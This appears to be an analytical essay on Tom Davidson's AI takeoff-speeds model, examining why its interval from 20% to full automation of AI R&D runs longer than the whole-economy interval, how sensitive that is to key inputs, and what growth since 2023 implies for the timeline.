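1.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 3.25 years

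AI R&D takes 1.75 years longer than the whole economy to go from 20% to 100% automation, but it still finishes first because it starts earlier. Counting from when R&D reaches 20%, R&D finishes after 5 years and the economy after 5.25. R&D is one order of magnitude (OOM) ahead throughout, a gap the economy takes two years to cover at the start but only three months by the end.

AI R&D takes longer than the whole economy only if progress speeds up. If every OOM took a year, both intervals would be 4 years. If progress slowed, so that the same five OOMs took 0.25, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 years, R&D would take 3.25 years and the economy 5.

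In the simulation, progress speeds up sharply near the end. The median time for software efficiency to double is 2.9 years when AI is ten years from being able to automate the whole economy, 2.4 years when it is five years away, 1.2 at two years and 0.2 at one. Chips follow almost the same pattern, with the doubling time falling from 3.1 years to 0.3. Reaching 20% early therefore lengthens the AI R&D interval much more than reaching 100% early shortens it.

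Davidson's model produces the longer interval even though it assumes that R&D tasks take slightly less training than tasks in the economy. The interval is therefore not evidence that the last research tasks are especially hard to automate, though they may be, perhaps because they call for good judgment about which experiments to run.

### Switching automation off

If the explanation is right, the difference should shrink or reverse when AI doesn't speed up research. The *Takeoff speeds report* makes it possible to check this, because Davidson ran five scenarios both with and without the speed-up from AI automation. "Short", "medium" and "long" refer to how soon AGI arrives, and all the figures are in years:

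| Scenario | R&D, with automation | Economy, with automation | R&D, without | Economy, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, best guess | 4.4 | 3.7 | 8.8 | 16.5 |
| Medium, best guess | 5.5 | 5.0 | 12.5 | 14.0 |
| Long, best guess | 18.0 | 15.7 | 56.8 | 63.6 |
| Medium, aggressive | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Medium, conservative | 32.3 | 27.0 | 49.4 | 46.5 |

AI R&D takes longer than the whole economy in all five scenarios with automation included, but in only one when it is removed. In the medium best guess, for instance, removing automation changes R&D from half a year slower than the economy to a year and a half faster.

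Davidson uses these runs to measure how much automation speeds up takeoff. He doesn't discuss what they imply about the difference between the two intervals, which is that in most of these scenarios R&D takes longer only because automation makes progress accelerate. In every scenario, automation shortens the economy interval by a larger factor than the R&D interval. In the medium best guess, the factors are 2.8 for the economy and 2.3 for R&D.

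The reversal makes sense because, without help from AI, the largest training run grows fastest before its share of the world's chips reaches the limit. R&D starts crossing its gap earlier than the economy does, so it gets more of this fast growth. The effect should be greatest when AGI is easy to train, since developers will then have used only a small share of the chips when the crossing begins. This fits the short scenario, where, without automation, R&D crosses its gap almost eight years faster than the economy.

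The conservative scenario is the exception, because AI R&D takes 2.9 years longer than the whole economy there even without automation. Something else must be making progress accelerate, possibly rising research budgets, which take many years to have their full effect in this model. Automation still widens the difference to 5.3 years.

The main Monte Carlo results also fit the explanation, though the comparison is rough because it compares single runs with medians. The economy interval falls from 5.0 years in the best-guess run to about 3 years in the Monte Carlo. Davidson attributes roughly a year of the drop to the narrower gap and roughly another year to the possibility that R&D is much easier to automate than the economy. According to his footnote, that possibility should speed up takeoff only for the economy. The R&D interval falls by less, from 5.5 years to 4.3, which is about what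 the narrower gap would produce alone.

All of these runs use the same code, so they can show why the model gives a longer interval for R&D than for the whole economy, but not that the real interval will be longer. That depends on whether automating research speeds it up as much as Davidson assumes. If a shortage of computing power for experiments kept progress at a steady pace while AI took over the work, the two intervals would be about the same length, and R&D's could even be shorter.

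## Which inputs move the estimate, and how they look now

To find out which inputs matter most, Davidson moved each one from its conservative value to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. He ranks these seven as the most important for takeoff speed:

| Rank | Input | Change that speeds up takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AGI training requirement | Lower |
| 2 | Effective FLOP gap | Narrower |
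| 3 | Penalty for parallel research | Smaller |
| 4 | Returns to software research | Higher |
| 5 | Ease of automating R&D compared with the economy | Greater, for the economy interval |
| 6 | How much the remaining human tasks hold back research | Less |
| 7 | How far longer thinking can replace a larger training run | Further |

Epoch AI calls changing one input at a time a "superficial" sensitivity analysis. The effect of each input depends on the values of the others. For instance, the returns to software research matter a great deal if the gap is 6 OOMs, but hardly matter if it is 1 OOM, because a developer can cross that gap just by using more of the world's chips. The outside reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* therefore asked Davidson to average each input's effect over many settings of the others and to test inputs in pairs.

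### A training requirement 100,000 times lower

Davidson knew that his median training requirement of about 10³⁶ FLOP was high compared with some other people's estimates, so he repeated the Monte Carlo with a median of about 10³¹. The median date for automating the whole economy moved from 2043 to 2034. The intervals, in years, changed much less evenly:

| Percentile | R&D, 10³⁶ | R&D, 10³¹ | Economy, 10³⁶ | Economy, 10³¹ |
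|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 10th | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 50th | 4.3 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 90th | 14.6 | 9.1 | 12.5 | 6.1 |

The economy median falls by 41% and the R&D median by only 14%. At the fast end, the R&D interval even gets slightly longer.

A lower requirement shortens both intervals because it limits the gap and leaves more room to increase the largest run's share of the world's chips. The R&D interval may shorten less because of the timing of wake-up. Wake-up comes about 1.3 OOMs before AI can automate 20% of the economy if the gap is 4 OOMs, but only about 0.65 OOMs before if the gap is 2 OOMs, because the whole curve shrinks with the gap. Suppose R&D tasks need one OOM less training than tasks in the economy. With the wider gap, AI then reaches 20% of R&D just after wake-up. With the narrower gap, it gets there before wake-up, so the R&D interval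 starts while spending is still growing slowly. Davidson's tables don't include a test of this explanation, but it would account for the longer R&D intervals at the fast end.

The ease of automating R&D also affects the two intervals differently. Suppose again that successive OOMs take 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 years, counting from when AI can do 20% of R&D, and that a sixth takes 0.1. With a gap of 4 OOMs for both R&D and the economy, the intervals are:

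| R&D's head start | R&D interval | Economy interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 5 years |
| 1 OOM | 5 years | 3.25 years |
| 2 OOMs | 5 years | 1.85 years |

With a longer head start, the economy interval excludes more of the slow years, but the R&D interval still includes all of them. In the full model, the R&D interval would change somewhat. An earlier start might come before wake-up, which would lengthen the interval, or leave more unused chips for the largest run, which would shorten it.

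### Is the gap really 4 OOMs?

The outside reviewer thought the evidence for the gap was one of the report's most serious weaknesses. The gap should measure how much harder the hardest paid task is for AI than the easiest one. The improvement AI needs to get from beginner to champion at Go is poor evidence about this, because only the very best players make a living from the game.

The reviewer also argued that several of Davidson's figures are minimums, so he shouldn't average them. If one kind of evidence implies a gap of at least 2 OOMs and another implies at least 4, the gap is at least 4, not 3. Minimums can also add up. Language tasks might span 4 OOMs, and tasks that AI learns by trial and error might need another 4, which would put more than 8 OOMs between the easiest and hardest tasks. The wider gap matters only if people would pay for the tasks at both ends.

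This is a good argument for a gap wider than 4 OOMs, although it doesn't rebut Davidson's point that firms find it hard to automate only part of a job. Its implications for AI R&D are less clear, because the relevant tasks there range from routine coding to designing chips and choosing experiments, while Davidson's evidence is about tasks in general. The reviewer argued that AI research might be automatable early because computers can check whether code works, benchmarks make progress easy to measure, and the work involves few physical obstacles. These reasons support an early start more than a short interval from 20% to 100%, because they apply best to the easiest research tasks.

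### Extra researchers and extra thinking

The penalty for parallel research ranks third because AI could increase the amount of research enormously in a short time. Davidson calculates effective research by raising the amount of research to a power of about two-thirds, so 1,000 times as much research would increase effective research about 100-fold. With a power of 0.1, effective research would only double.

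One reason to choose a lower power is that rival companies keep their results secret and repeat each other's work. However, copies of an AI system can share what they learn more easily than people in different companies can, and an assistant that makes each researcher faster doesn't add parallel projects. With Davidson's best guesses for the other inputs, cutting the power from 0.7 to 0.1 delays full automation of the economy from about 2040 to 2045. The effect on the length of the R&D interval could be quite different.

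Longer thinking can substitute for a larger training run. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. On his best guesses, the world could run about 10 trillion copies of AGI by the time it could train one, so there would be plenty of computing power for longer thinking. He thinks this could reduce the training run needed for full automation by 1 to 3 OOMs, and including it brings his best-guess date forward by about five years.

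Davidson had disabled this trade-off in the version the reviewer read, and the reviewer strongly disagreed. Developers have since made long reasoning a standard part of their leading systems, which supports the reviewer. The effect on the interval depends on when longer reasoning helps most. If it reduced the requirements for 20% and 100% automation equally, both dates would come sooner and the interval would stay about the same. If it helped more near the end, when there is more computing power to spare, the interval would shorten.

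### What the model leaves out

Many events could delay AI without lengthening the interval. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of advanced chips, and copyright rulings could take away training data. If the disruption ended before AI automated 20% of R&D, it would delay both ends of the interval equally. The omissions below matter more because they could change the pace after 20%.

**Delays in using new AI.** In Davidson's model, developers use better software immediately. This simplification is reasonable while software efficiency takes years to double, but a year before full automation the median doubling time is only about ten weeks, and large training runs can take months. The reviewer pointed out that growth can keep accelerating without limit only if the delay between finding an improvement and using it shrinks towards zero. Davidson partly allows for delays by using a narrower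 gap, but the reviewer doubted that this could reproduce their effect on the path of takeoff. A fixed delay would mostly lengthen the last stage, so it would add proportionally more to a one-year R&D interval than to a ten-year one.

**Data.** Davidson suggests that a fuller model could have a single gap that developers cross with more computation, better data or both. Including data could lengthen or shorten the estimate, but he notes that, unlike other inputs, the supply of high-quality data wasn't doubling every one to three years. This may slow AI R&D less than most fields, because automatic checks let developers generate large amounts of training data for code, though they don't help much with judging which research question is worth a month of work.

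The model includes **computing power for experiments** as an input to software research, so the dispute is about how much it limits progress. The reviewer argued that it may limit progress less because researchers can often estimate how a new design will perform at full scale from tests that use several orders of magnitude less computation. Those tests might not need to grow along with the largest training runs. However, this approach doesn't work for changes whose benefits appear only in large models.

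**Sudden jumps.** The reviewer would not have been shocked if a new technique had taken AI to full automation within a few years. They gave chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, as an example of this kind of advance, and thought a measure of algorithmic efficiency would miss such improvements. But they thought that if progress followed Davidson's model, takeoff could be slower than he predicted, because he had probably underestimated the gap. Their criticisms therefore widen the range of plausible intervals in both directions.

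### Faster growth than Davidson expected

The reviewer also asked for tests of the model against real events. Growth in its inputs since 2023 provides one. Epoch's trend data, as they stood in early 2025, allow this comparison with the rates Davidson assumed for the period after wake-up:

| Yearly growth | Davidson, after wake-up | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent on the largest run | 2.6 times at first | 2.5 times |
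| FLOP per dollar | 1.3 times | 1.35 to 1.6 times |
| Software efficiency | 1.4 times | about 3 times |
| Effective compute | about 5 times, later 2.5 | about 12 times |

Davidson was close on hardware. He was also accurate on the rate of spending growth, but he predicted it would begin about a decade too late, with a median wake-up date of 2036. His biggest error was on software progress, for which he had deliberately chosen a slow rate.

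The time needed to cross a gap of 4 OOMs, without any help from AI, is:

years = 4 ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth in effective compute)

This gives 10 years at 2.5 times a year and 3.7 years at 12 times a year. The comparison slightly exaggerates the change, because Davidson expected faster growth at first and his simple case took about 8 years. Still, even without AI automating any research, growth at the 2025 rate would cross the gap in less time than his median R&D interval.

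That assumes the growth continues. If spending keeps rising 2.5-fold a year, leading developers will each need to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres by around 2030. Spending that rises early also uses up room for growth that Davidson expected to be available during takeoff. The result depends heavily on how long each kind of growth lasts:

| Computation, yearly | Algorithms, yearly | Years to cross 4 OOMs |
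|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3 times | 3.7 |
| 4 times | 6 times | 2.9 |
| No growth | 3 times | 8.4 |
| No growth | 6 times | 5.1 |

A yearly tripling of software efficiency could also come from either fast growth in software research or high returns to it, and the tripling alone can't show which. If the returns are 1.25, as Davidson assumed, cumulative research must grow 2.4-fold each year to produce the tripling. If research grows only 1.5-fold, the returns must be about 2.7. The difference matters for the rest of takeoff because higher returns would make software progress accelerate much more once AI did the research, whereas with lower returns progress would slow when companies could no longer expand their research so quickly.

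The reviewer had another reason to think Davidson underestimated software. Davidson treats a better algorithm as multiplying computation by a fixed amount, but some algorithms help more as training runs grow. The reviewer calculated that the advantage of transformers, the design behind today's language models, over an older design called the LSTM would grow about 150-fold between 10²⁴ and 10³⁶ FLOP. This affects the date of AGI more than the interval, because if physical computation grew 100-fold during takeoff, the same formula implies that the advantage would grow only about 2.3-fold.

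### A lower requirement and a shorter interval

We can also roughly estimate the training requirement from what current AI can do. If, at the end of 2024, AI trained with about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute could readily automate 2.5% of AI R&D, Davidson's best-guess curve would put full automation at about 2 × 10³² FLOP. This is nearly 4 OOMs below his median, but the 2.5% is a guess, and the calculation relies on the early part of the curve, whose shape he chose partly for convenience.

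By itself, a requirement between 10³¹ and 10³⁶ would probably give an R&D median between 3.7 and 4.3 years. The faster growth rates matter more. With both changes, the central run of Davidson's model takes two to three years from wake-up to full automation of the economy, instead of about four. This is only an approximation of the R&D interval, but a fair one, because the median dates for wake-up and 20% of R&D were only about a month apart in his original simulation. A separate projection uses the same assumptions, slows growth gradually, and adds help from AI only near the end. It reaches 20% of R&D around the end of 2026 and 100% around the end of 2028.

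Two to three years therefore seems a reasonable central estimate if growth stays close to its 2025 rate. But the estimate comes from single runs, so it doesn't replace Davidson's reported median of 10,000 runs, and it omits the same delays and bottlenecks as his model.

### Has AI reached 20% of AI R&D?

Laboratories' own figures are not enough to settle this. The share of code that AI writes is weak evidence about the rest of research. Staff estimates of how much faster they work are more useful, but doubling an engineer's coding speed does not double the lab's research output.

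A reliable estimate of how much AI increases total research input would be better evidence. Davidson's formula gives a lower and an upper limit on the increase at each level of automation, and working backwards gives a range of automation for each increase:

| Research input compared with no AI | Share of tasks automated |
|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 7% to 20% |
| 1.5 times | 13% to 33% |
| 2 times | 21% to 50% |
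| 3 times | 31% to 67% |

On these assumptions, a lab would need to show that AI had roughly doubled its research input before anyone could be confident that it had passed 20% automation. Faster progress would be only a rough measure of that increase, because progress also depends on chips for experiments and on how much researchers duplicate each other's work. If the lab had been slow to adopt its own AI, the increase would also be smaller than the AI could provide.

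Benchmarks have a different weakness, in that their tasks come with a clear goal and a score, and someone would still have to work out how much of real research resembles them. In late 2024, METR found that leading AI systems did about as well on research engineering tasks of this kind as people given about four hours, while people with more time improved faster than the AI did. Those systems are now two years old, and newer ones would do better.

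Evidence from AI labs also covers only the software part of AI R&D, where AI could pass 20% automation well before it does in chip design. The 2026 date above is therefore a projection that software evidence alone can't confirm.

METR forecasts near-complete automation in about 2032. Counting back Davidson's median of 4.3 years from the start of 2032 would put the 20% mark in late 2027. If AI has already passed that mark and METR's date is right, the interval will be longer than Davidson's median, despite the faster growth in computing power and algorithms.
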